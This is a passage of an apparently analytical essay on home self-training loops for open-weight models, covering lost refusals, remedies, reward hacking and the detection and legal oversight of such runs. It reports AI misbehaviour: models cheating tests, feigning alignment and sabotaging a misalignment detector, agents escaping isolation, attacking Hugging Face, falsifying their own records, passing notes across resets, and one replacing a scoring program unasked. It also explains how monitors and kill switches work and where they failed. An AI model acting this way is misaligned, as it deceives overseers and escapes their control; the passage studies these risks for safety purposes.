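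Some other comparisons could separate the causes more cleanly. Training a copy on coding problems from people, for the same number of steps, would show whether it matters who writes the tasks. Reusing the tasks from the first few steps throughout the run would remove any drift. Random rewards would remove the incentive to finish, and a loop that included some harmful requests and paid for refusing them would reverse it. If refusals fell by about the same amount in the first three of these runs, forgetting would be the likely explanation. The runs should start from a chat model, because a base model's losses may be too small to compare. (None of these explanations requires the model to have cheated, although reward hacking can also spread into other misbehaviour.)

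### How much the remedies restored

One option is to repair the model after self-training. Shao and colleagues gave the general 7B model a short round of DPO, using 1,000 pairs of responses from an existing safety dataset. Its HarmBench score rose from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, against 64.0 before self-training. They call this insufficient, but the remaining gap is only five requests out of 400, which could easily be chance. A bigger limitation is that this model had lost the least on HarmBench, so the test doesn't show whether 1,000 pairs would be enough for a chat model that had lost 25 points.

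Another option is to protect the refusals during training. Liu, Fu and Ho first tried adding a safety score from a separate reward model to the loop's own reward. This slowed the decline, but the models' abilities improved less.

Their main proposal works inside the model. A transcoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, lets them find the features that contribute most to refusals. These make up 1.2 to 1.8 percent of the total. When the researchers switched them off in the Llama model, refusals fell from 96.2 to 48.7 percent, while altering an equal number of random features had no consistent effect. The training program then penalises changes to the refusal features at every step:

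change in weights = step size × (direction that improves the task reward − λ × direction that disturbs the refusal features)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, the refusal rate stayed above 95 percent, even in the 5,000-step run. Ability fell only slightly, with a 9B Gemma model averaging 64.58 on the ability tests with the penalty and 64.72 without it.

No other remedy tested on these loops worked nearly as well, but there are several reasons for doubt. The paper gives λ as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, and its own tests suggest that a small value protects too little. At 0.8, the paper reports that the model refuses up to 18 percent of harmless requests, which would be a nuisance in daily use. About half of the Llama model's refusals remained without the chosen features, so other parts of the model must contribute. *SafeEvo* also found that the components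 behind refusals shift gradually during safety training and that different sets can do the same job, so a fixed list could miss some of them. The method also needs a transcoder made for the particular model, which is a practical obstacle for home users.

A loop can also test each new version and reject it if it has become less safe. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a system that does this for changes to a model's prompt, not its weights. Over seven rounds, the system produced eight candidate prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5. It accepted two, rejected five, and was interrupted while testing the other. The accepted changes reduced refusals of harmless requests from 33.3 to 26.7 percent and unsafe behaviour from 1.1 percent to zero.

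Those percentages come from a small test. One unsafe response out of 90 is 1.1 percent, so the gate was reacting to differences of one or two responses. It rejected one good proposal because a technical error had removed a test item, which made one unsafe response out of 89 count as worse than one out of 90. A gate for weight updates would need a larger test and some allowance for chance.

### Whether a home user has reason to bother

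Someone who trains a small model to solve mathematics problems on their own computer may not care whether it still refuses to write malware, since nobody will ask it to. Some users would welcome fewer refusals. Repairing the model's safety behaviour matters much more if it will act as an agent with access to its owner's files, email or money. If a phishing site tricks such an agent, the owner is the likely victim. Anyone who shares the trained weights also passes the weakened safety behaviour on to other people.

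AZR's practice tasks contain no harmful requests, so its rewards and its scores on ordinary tests can keep rising while the model's refusals disappear. Detecting this takes a separate safety test, which needs little compute. At Shao and colleagues' limit of 4,096 tokens per response, answering the 400 HarmBench requests takes at most 1.6 million tokens, less than 0.1 percent of the 1.9 billion estimated for an AZR run. Testing every ten steps for 500 steps would add at most about 4 percent, plus the compute for a judging model.

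An automatic gate should compare each version with the starting model as well as the previous version. A loss of 25 points over 500 steps averages half a point every ten steps, or two requests out of 400, so a gate that compared each version only with the previous one would probably miss most of the decline. If the loop trains an adapter and saves copies, the owner can return to the last acceptable copy or remove the adapter to recover the original model.

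## Whether a loop could produce a system that pursues goals

A model that no longer refuses harmful requests still waits for someone to make one. A more serious worry is that an unattended loop could produce a system that pursues an outcome nobody asked for. The argument has five steps:

1. Training on tasks with many steps rewards persistence.
2. No person chooses the tasks, so nobody decides what the persistence is for.
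3. The reward strengthens whatever keeps earning it, intended or not.
4. The model comes to pursue something that outlasts a single task.
5. It acts to keep the loop running or to gain more access, because either helps it reach that outcome.

An agent that tries another command when the first one fails is already goal-directed, in the sense that it changes course to reach the same outcome. Users want this within a task. But the argument depends on a goal that carries over from one task to the next, and there is much less evidence for that than for persistence within a task.

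### The objective in the code and the goal in the model

The training code contains an objective, such as earning one point for matching Python's output, but the trained model may not have this objective or any other. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, distinguishes a base optimiser from a mesa-optimiser. The base optimiser is the learning algorithm, which searches for weights that do well on the objective. A mesa-optimiser is a trained network that itself runs an optimisation. Training need not produce a mesa-optimiser, and if it does, the network's goal may differ from the objective in the code.

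A loop that trains on Python puzzles could produce at least three kinds of model. One works out what the program returns. Another aims for whatever answer the checker will accept. A third has no aim, only many habits that usually give the right answer. As long as only correct answers pass the checker, all three can earn the same reward, so the reward can't show which one the loop has produced.

Alex Turner argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning need not produce a model that seeks reward. In policy-gradient training, which includes GRPO, the reward only scales a change in the weights. The change strengthens whatever processing led to the rewarded text, and that processing need not involve seeking reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it would reliably rather get reward without completing the task than complete the task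 without reward. For example, a reward optimiser whose task is to eat pizza would choose getting the reward without eating pizza over eating pizza without getting the reward.

Turner's argument is a good reason not to treat reward-seeking as the default. It doesn't rule out that a model could learn some other goal, or read about how graders work and start to try to satisfy them.

*Two notions of a goal*, an essay that discusses Turner's argument, distinguishes agents that finish learning before they start work from agents that keep learning as they work. A self-training loop with no planned end is the second kind, because what the model writes affects what it later trains on. A habit, such as a proposer's preference for long multiplication, can therefore reinforce itself without any aim behind it. From outside, this could look like a model protecting its preferences.

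### What the reward strengthens

Rewarding success also reinforces persistence. Suppose a task has three obstacles, and each attempt to get past one works half the time. A model that tries each obstacle once finishes 12.5 percent of the time, and a model that tries each up to twice finishes 42 percent of the time. If half of the rollouts allow second tries, those rollouts account for 77 percent of the successes, so training makes second tries more common.

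A check on the outcome can't distinguish a permitted alternative route from a forbidden one. This matters most when the task is impossible. If all eight attempts fail, GRPO gets no learning signal. If one passes the check by cheating, its advantage is +2.65, and the cheat becomes more likely. AZR's formula also gives the proposer its highest reward for a task that exactly one attempt passes, even if that attempt cheated. A loop with a weak check could therefore reward one role for writing impossible tasks and the other for cheating on them.

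The published loops have some protection against this. Every AZR puzzle has an answer, and the solver can't alter the checker. Zhou and colleagues required a sample solution for each task, and Wei and colleagues restored the original test files before scoring. Weaker filters, such as R-Zero's, let many invalid questions through.

The model generates the tasks, but people still choose the subject, the format and the prompts. Researchers have observed tasks becoming repetitive or convoluted, but this drift stayed within those limits and did not lead to tasks about gaining access or avoiding shutdown.

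Reward certainly strengthens unintended behaviour. The model that answered 0 to every question had found an answer that was repeatedly rewarded. But this was a habit, and it did not involve the model changing its approach.

### When learning to cheat changes other behaviour

A model that learns to cheat may change in other ways. Anthropic tested this in a November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about manipulating its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to be aligned, though nobody had trained it to do any of this.

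When someone asked about its goals, the model reasoned in one sample that its real aim was to hack Anthropic's servers, then gave a harmless answer. When the researchers asked it for help with code for the study itself, it wrote a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback improved its behaviour in conversation but not in programming.

Instructions during training that strictly warned against cheating led to more of the other misbehaviour, while instructions that permitted cheating greatly reduced it. Anthropic's explanation is that a model with permission no longer links cheating to deception and sabotage. If so, how far cheating spreads to other misbehaviour depends on what the model associates with cheating, as well as on the reward.

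The closest experiment to a home set-up is from the UK AI Security Institute. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated Anthropic's design with open models and open-source tools. They trained four models, from 7B to 120B, on programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 percent. They also left three ways to cheat, such as ending the program with a success code before the tests could run. In one version, they described the cheats in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. In the other, they first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the cheats.

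All four models learned to use the cheats under most settings when the cheats were in the prompt. With the documents, the two Olmo models learned to use them but the two GPT-OSS models did not. The wider misbehaviour was uneven. One of the worst models, a 7B Olmo, averaged 12.8 percent misaligned responses across six tests, but its rate was 65 percent on a test of whether it would frame a colleague and 5.5 percent or lower on the other five. A comparison model that had the same training but no way to cheat also became slightly more misaligned, so cheating can't explain all of the change.

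Golechha and colleagues also found that a model's written reasoning can be misleading. A 32B model more often cheated while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem when the penalty for drifting from the reference copy was stronger.

These results make it plausible that cheating could affect a small open model's wider behaviour. They don't show that the model has a lasting goal, because it may give more bad answers in several unrelated tests without there being any one outcome it keeps trying to reach.

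### Cheating that passes from agent to agent

Cheating can also spread without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, all using models with fixed weights. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade agents from treating the test inputs specially and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

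Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which are small enough for home users to train, also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

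It took little to start the cheating. When a lone agent's prompt included a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. Rejecting the cheats did not reliably prevent more. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

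The follow-up tasks are the most informative about lasting goals. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were given a second problem with an empty record. When it came in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first problem had also come with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. In networks of 256 agents, where no cheat was ever labelled as accepted, cheating reached 30 percent on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. The tendency to cheat seems to have depended mainly on the text the agents could read, and it largely disappeared when that text was gone.

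A self-training loop could make such a tendency permanent, because it keeps a record of past work and updates the weights. In AZR, a flawed task that passes the checks can serve as an example for later tasks, and training can then build the pattern into the weights. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats in a training set cause lasting misalignment, and this has not been tested in self-training loops.

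Saved notes can also let an agent repeat a cheat in later runs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that worked on mathematical proofs in Lean. One found that the grader allowed it to redefine the symbols in a theorem, which made an unproven conjecture trivially true. It saved the trick in its memory for future runs. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Lean had checked the proofs correctly, but the surrounding program didn't protect the meaning of the theorems. A theorem-proving loop could have the same weakness.

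### Agents that studied their scorer

The clearest case of agents working around obstacles to reach an outcome comes from July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. This test requires an agent to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way.

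*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software cache. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

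The investigators had an AI model label the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Agents could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive for about 60 percent of them was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30 percent it was to find solutions or other agents' records. METR didn't have time to check these labels in detail.

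The agents worked out within hours how to calculate the flags. They kept going because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have just submitted the flags. Instead, they spent days trying to replace the target programs, falsify records of their own commands and learn how the scorer worked. They changed methods repeatedly but kept trying to get a passing score.

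The effort also outlasted individual agents. One that was running out of budget passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task, and others backed up their notes in case a reset erased them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how, on 19 July, agents running a different model used key material and code left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access. The access carried over through these files, without any training.

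It is less clear whether these agents were reward optimisers in Turner's sense. They worked hard to get a passing score without solving the task, but many had been given an impossible task, so they never had to choose between solving it and passing. Some also gave up their own chances to help the group, for example by ending their runs early to gather information about the scorer, though several of these believed they had already disqualified themselves. This behaviour fits neither an agent that cares only about its own score nor one that tries to keep itself running. The agents did seek more access, but mainly to pass the test.

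Other evidence suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on the situation. OpenAI blames impossible tasks, persistence over long tasks and messages between agents. It found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A stable goal should be less sensitive to a change of prompt, although the software may also have restricted what the agents could do. The teamwork also had a precedent in training. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and encourages them to reach objectives together.

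The agents that METR studied may not be typical of the tens of thousands that OpenAI ran. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. About 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased model. The investigators could read its transcripts but couldn't run it, and the agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour.

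None of this evidence comes from a small local loop. Anthropic trained its model in its own programming environments, Vaid's agents did not learn, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's models and computers. The experiment by Golechha and colleagues came closest to one, but the researchers chose the problems and built in the ways to cheat.

### The case against goals in a small loop

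In AZR, the solver writes one response and stops. It meets no obstacles in the outside world and cannot try again after seeing a result. The next task starts with a new prompt, and only the weights carry over. Vaid's follow-up tasks suggest that much of a bad tendency can disappear in a reset like this.

The training formula also works against plans that span several tasks, because it never rewards a rollout for what happens in a later one. Suppose a solver could make later tasks easier by failing the current one. The failure would get a negative advantage immediately, while the benefit would go to later rollouts, so training would discourage failing on purpose. A habit can still perpetuate itself through the tasks it leads the model to write.

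The model also has no way to keep the loop running. It can't see or edit the training program, and it has no command for extending a run or buying more computing time. The main exception is the interpreter, which runs whatever code the proposer writes, so the model's isolation depends on the sandbox being secure.

Finally, most loops stop improving after a few rounds, and the skills they teach often apply only to the practice tasks. Long-range planning would have to emerge from short puzzles within a few hundred small updates. Habits learned from reward, together with what the base model already contained, are a much simpler explanation for anything strange such a model writes. The case against goal pursuit is close to decisive for AZR or R-Zero on a home computer.

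### If an agent ran the loop

Most of these obstacles are design choices, and a user could remove them by giving a coding agent access to the training folder and asking it to keep improving a model overnight. Parts of this arrangement already exist. In Danau5tin's project, a large model writes complete training jobs for a small one. In one of the hobbyist experiments, the agent in charge replaced a faulty scoring program without asking anyone.

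An agent that manages a training run would have to work around crashes, full disks and failed downloads over many hours, instead of solving short puzzles. Its notes and scripts stay on the disk when its context is cleared, so a plan can survive even if the weights don't change.

Rewards could also cover much longer stretches of activity, such as a whole training job in Danau5tin's project. If more training produces a better result, extending the time limit or finding a second graphics card directly increases the reward. An agent could learn to do both without any wish to survive, because they help get the job done. This is the most plausible route to the last step of the argument.

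The agent would also have access to the scoring program, so it could raise the score by improving the model or by changing how the program calculates the score. A legitimate fix to the program can look much like cheating. Chen and colleagues think the safety stakes are highest in closed loops that also modify their own evaluators. A hidden test that the agent can't read or change would restore a fixed outside check.

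Such an agent could also postpone the stall by downloading new documents or a better base model, but it would need considerable skill. A small model that rewrites its own loop is much more likely to break it than to become dangerous. In Fan and colleagues' tests, 4B and 9B models ruined their own weights.

The more realistic setup is a capable agent that trains a small model. The main concern is then what the agent itself pursues, which would come from its earlier training. The loop would give it time, tools and a score to raise. If the loop also updated the agent's weights, it could strengthen whatever methods had raised that score.

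### Telling a skilled solver from a system with lasting goals

High scores can't distinguish a system that pursues goals from one that doesn't, since both can do well on tasks. The difference should appear when circumstances change but the outcome the system works towards stays the same. The following tests would check for this difference.

| Test | Expected from a skilled solver | Sign of a lasting goal | Results for self-trained models |
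|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the context and notes, then set unrelated tasks | It works on each new task | It steers different tasks towards one outcome | None found |
| Offer a pass without a solution, or a solution without a pass | It solves the task or reports a problem | It reliably takes the pass, under many different prompts | None found |
| Block the route to an outcome | It tries other permitted routes, then stops | It returns to the same outcome in later tasks | None found |
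| Leave unneeded credentials or computing power within reach | It leaves them alone | It collects them across unrelated tasks | None found |
| Mention that the run will end or that someone will replace the model | It carries on with the task | It tries to prevent this, or hides its behaviour | None found |

A single positive result would be weak evidence that a loop had produced a system that pursues goals. A model may take a shortcut because the prompt hints at it, or talk about survival because its training data includes stories about robots. The behaviour would have to recur across prompts, and to be attributed to the loop, it would also have to be stronger than in the base model. Actions are better evidence than written reasoning, because models have cheated while describing honest work.

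Researchers have tested self-trained models for refusals and for unsafe actions that a user requests. Shao and colleagues came nearest to testing for goals when they had GPT-4o judge whether SEAgent intended to do something unsafe, but the agent was still following someone's instructions.

Some of the missing tests would be fairly easy to run. Golechha and colleagues published their code, and their tests include whether a model will disrupt a monitor and whether it will frame a colleague. The weights of the AZR models and their base models are also public.

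## Who could notice a loop on a private machine

Running these tests requires the model's weights, and after a private loop only the owner has them. Outsiders would have to notice the run some other way. How much they can see depends mainly on whose computers the run uses.

### Four places to train a model

The table lists who is in a position to see each part of a run, whether or not they look.

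| | Laboratory's own cluster | Hosted training service | Rented processors | Owned machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and training data | Laboratory | Customer and service | Customer, and the cloud firm if it inspects the machine | Owner |
| Rewards | Laboratory | Customer and service, though the scoring program may stay with the customer | Customer, and the cloud firm if it inspects the machine | Owner |
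| Checkpoints (saved weights) | Laboratory | Customer and service | Customer, and the cloud firm if it inspects the disk | Owner |
| Outgoing connections | Laboratory | Service, for its own machines only | Customer and cloud firm | Owner and internet provider |
| Who can stop the run | Laboratory | Customer or service | Customer or cloud firm | Owner |

A hosted service sees more than any other outsider because the model trains on its machines, as in part of Danau5tin's project, but it may still not understand what it sees. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites work by Halawi and colleagues on covert malicious fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a model on examples that look harmless individually but together teach it to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. With a self-training loop, the customer doesn't need to hide anything, because the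 model's refusals can fade even when it trains on harmless Python puzzles.

A cloud firm's bill for an AZR-style run would show one graphics card in constant use for two or three weeks, but the same usage could come from rendering a film. The firm controls the machine and could in principle read its disk and memory, but customers can encrypt the disk, and some newer processors encrypt memory too.

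A run on an owned machine leaves very few traces outside the house. The model-sharing site records a download of about 15 GB, but not what the user did with it. The electricity meter registers about 450 extra watts, less than a third of what a portable heater uses. After the download, the loop needs no internet connection. Some owners give up part of this privacy for convenience by running the model's code in an online sandbox or sending training logs to a web dashboard.

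### What OpenAI can see and stop

In a laboratory, one organisation controls the model, the training program and the network. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes controls the company introduced after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI now trains its most capable models with no live internet access. Each model works in a sandbox with few privileges, virtual machines separate the work from the underlying computer, and a barrier cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. For tasks that need web pages, agents browse a stored collection, which Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* calls an "offline world".

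OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models attack these barriers. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that an earlier version of the system kept a few outside connections for purposes such as logging and authentication, and that the models found weaknesses in almost every one. Engadget reports that agents also escaped from virtual machines and found a way to pass messages by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses in the virtual machines and now checks for agents that try to collaborate.

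While a model uses tools, classifiers check its internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to other models, which examine the reasoning, the tool actions and the sequence of events. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) says these checks add about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

In one case at OpenAI, noticing a problem was easier than stopping it. In September, a research model in training gained limited internet access through a misconfigured DNS service, which translates web names into addresses, and reached an outside chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically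 as expected, which left staff unsure whether it should have stopped. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause a run if they could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes, so the response seems to have missed its own target. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until 1 October.

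The company's later remedy is a central system called Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A research job asks Control Room for an ID. Any job that involves agents needs an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
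3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
4. If a monitoring system decides to stop the job, Control Room withdraws the permission and the engine refuses further requests.

The last step takes up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores permissions to handle the number of requests. If Control Room fails, the engine refuses every request. OpenAI put the check in the engine because research programs are too varied and change too often to be relied on for safety. Control Room would not have resolved the uncertainty in September, because the 35 seconds start only after the decision to stop.

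A home user can copy the easiest parts of this design. Once the model and the code are on the disk, the loop can run with the network disconnected. The off switch can be outside the training program, such as a timer on another device. This matters most if an agent manages the run, because an agent that can edit the training folder could also edit a stopping rule kept there.

### What the owner sees

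Training programs mostly log averages. After each step, they typically record the mean reward, the average response length and some measures of how much the weights or the model's outputs are changing. Often they save the full text of the rollouts only if the user turns that setting on.

The reward is hard to interpret when the model also writes the tasks. Suppose a solver gets half of its practice tasks right in the first week. If the proposer makes the tasks harder at the same pace as the solver improves, the success rate is still half in the second week despite real progress. If the proposer drifts towards easier tasks, the success rate might rise to 80 percent even though the solver has learned nothing. In a voting loop, the reward can also rise because the solver's attempts increasingly agree on wrong answers, as in the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed.

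| What the log shows | Good explanation | Bad explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward rises | The solver is improving | Tasks are easier, or the solver is cheating | Test on fixed questions with known answers |
| Reward stays flat | Harder tasks match the solver's progress | Learning has stopped | Test on the same fixed questions |
| Responses get shorter | Reasoning is more efficient | The model gives one answer to everything | Read some rollouts |
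| Fewer tasks pass the gate | Easy tasks no longer qualify | The proposer is writing broken or repetitive tasks | Read some rejected tasks |

Lost caution doesn't appear in the log at all, so the owner has to run a separate safety test.

Reading rollouts is useful for finding common problems. If 5 percent of them contain a cheat, a random sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of including one. At 2,000 tokens each, those 60 rollouts are about as long as a novel. If only one in a thousand contains a cheat, the owner would need to read about 3,000 for the same chance. AZR's settings produce 192,000 training responses in 500 steps, so a person could easily miss a rare problem.

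A second open-weight model could read all of them. A 7B model would take about a day and a half on the consumer card assumed earlier, adding about 13 percent to a 12-day run. OpenAI's monitoring overhead is proportionally similar, but a 7B model would miss much that a stronger one would detect. Using the model being trained as the reader would be worse, because training changes its judgement along with its behaviour.

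### A home run measured against the law

Roughly 10²⁰ operations is near the high end of the earlier estimates for an AZR-style run, and would take one consumer graphics card about a month.

California's SB 53, already in force, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same threshold and counting method. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), at least in a version from before it was signed. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the governor signed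 the Illinois law in July. The Illinois and New York laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

In all three states, the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers of frontier models still have some duties, including reporting serious incidents.

Under a separate European Union rule, someone who significantly changes a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one, with a provider's legal duties. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or certain other kinds of output. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the Commission generally presumes a change is significant if it uses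 more than a third of the original training computation. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives substitute thresholds for when the modifier can't find out or estimate that original amount. They are a third of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced ones.

| Rule | Threshold in operations | Number of 10²⁰ runs |
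|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | 10²⁶ | 1,000,000 |
| EU, one third of Qwen2.5-7B's pretraining | 2.5 × 10²³ | 2,500 |
| EU, original unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33,000 |
| EU, original unknown, other general-purpose models | 3.3 × 10²² | 330 |

The state laws require adding Qwen2.5-7B's pretraining to the home training run. The total is about 7.6 × 10²³ operations, roughly 130 times below their threshold. One card would have to run for 26 years to reach the lowest figure in the table.

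Even the largest loop described earlier, the bug-planting project with its 512 H100s, would need more than 15 years to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations if each H100 sustained 400 trillion operations per second. At that rate, it would pass 3.3 × 10²² operations in about two days.

A hobbyist who further trained an open-weight model would probably not count as a frontier developer, even if the original model's training had exceeded 10²⁶ operations. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to reach that threshold, and the hobbyist would have used only a millionth of it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's law also excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models.

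State law does apply to the company that trained such a model. Under SB 53, "deploying" a frontier model includes making it available for others to modify, and a large developer that does so must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. The risks listed in the law include a model evading its user's control. The law can therefore require a developer to consider what might happen on private machines, but it doesn't enable anyone to observe them.

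Thresholds based on computing are a poor guide to how much a small run changes a model. A run of 10²⁰ operations uses about 0.013 percent of the computing used to pretrain Qwen2.5-7B, yet self-training of roughly this size almost eliminated one coder model's refusals to write malicious code. The EU's rule partly allows for this because the one-third figure is only a presumption, and the Commission can still assess how far a modification below it has changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In practice, nobody would start such an assessment for a model that stays on its owner's machine.

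California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future, which may require another law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. If the threshold were low enough to include home training runs, they could not. The law would apply to anyone who trains a model on a good graphics card for a month, and the state would have no way of finding them.

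### Where someone could step in

A developer's last chance to act is before it publishes the weights. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tested how dangerous further training could make it, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). In biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them with access to a web browser. In cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises similar to those in ExploitGym.

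The resulting models performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" level of risk in both fields. The retrained gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This is reassuring about home loops in those two fields, because Wallace and colleagues chose tasks to build dangerous skills and had a laboratory's resources. A 7B model that practises on its own Python puzzles has neither advantage. But the test can only cover methods available at the time, and a developer can't recall the weights if someone later finds a better method. The standard also changes over time when a model is compared with other open-weight models, since each release makes the next one look less significant.

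The two fields also leave out the behaviour that matters most for an unattended loop. A developer could run a public self-training loop on its model for a few hundred steps and then repeat its tests for refusals, cheating and attempts to gain access. For a 7B model, renting the hardware would cost a few hundred dollars at most, going by the earlier estimates.

Developers can also remove dangerous material, such as detailed work on pathogens, before pretraining. Much of what a self-training loop achieves comes from abilities already in the base model, so knowledge that was never there should be harder to develop. The main objection is that a user can put the material back. SPICE and Dr. Zero both build their tasks from documents, and a similar loop could use a folder of scientific papers. Filtering is less suited to skills like programming or persistence, which also make a model useful. It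 might remove the knowledge needed for a particular weapon, but it wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat on its tests.

Cloud firms could check who their customers are and ask about large training runs. This could work for something like the bug-planting project, since few customers rent hundreds of H100s at once. But a run of 10²⁰ operations costs about $350 on a rented consumer card, so a rule covering runs that small would require checks on students, artists and small businesses. People could also avoid the checks by buying their own card.

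Model-sharing sites could test what people upload. A 7B model could answer the 400 HarmBench requests in about ten minutes on a consumer graphics card, though judging the answers would take additional time. It is less clear what a site should do with the results. Some people remove refusals on purpose, often because a model rejects harmless requests, and banning such models would probably push them elsewhere. A label comparing each model's results with its base model's would at least warn people who plan to give the model access to their email or files.

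Such labels would also help people who merge models by combining the weights of several into one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites research by Hammoud and colleagues on how one misaligned model can spoil a merged one. But a site could not test a model that nobody uploads, so this option covers the spread of self-trained models, not the loops themselves.

### What open weights let outsiders find

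Restricting open-weight models would make private loops harder to start, but it would also remove much of the evidence about what such loops do. Shao and colleagues could measure the loss of refusals because both the base models and the Absolute Zero team's trained models were public. Liu, Fu and Ho needed access to the models' internal activity to find the features behind refusals. Other groups found the later declines in R-Zero by running its code for more rounds than its developers had.

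Outsiders studying closed models depend on the access the company gives them. Even METR, which had unusual access to OpenAI's transcripts, could not run the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. With an open-weight model, a researcher who doubts a result can change one part of the training and check whether it still occurs.

Public research can also help predict the results of private runs. Others have measured a drop in refusals with similar models and settings, so someone who downloads AZR's code and trains a chat model for 500 steps will probably get a model that refuses less often. The prediction becomes less reliable the more the owner changes the setup, and it can't identify a particular run that has gone wrong. But the code's publishers can use it to add a warning, or a safety test that runs by default. A default would probably reach more home users than any law,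 since most people who try such a loop start from somebody else's code.

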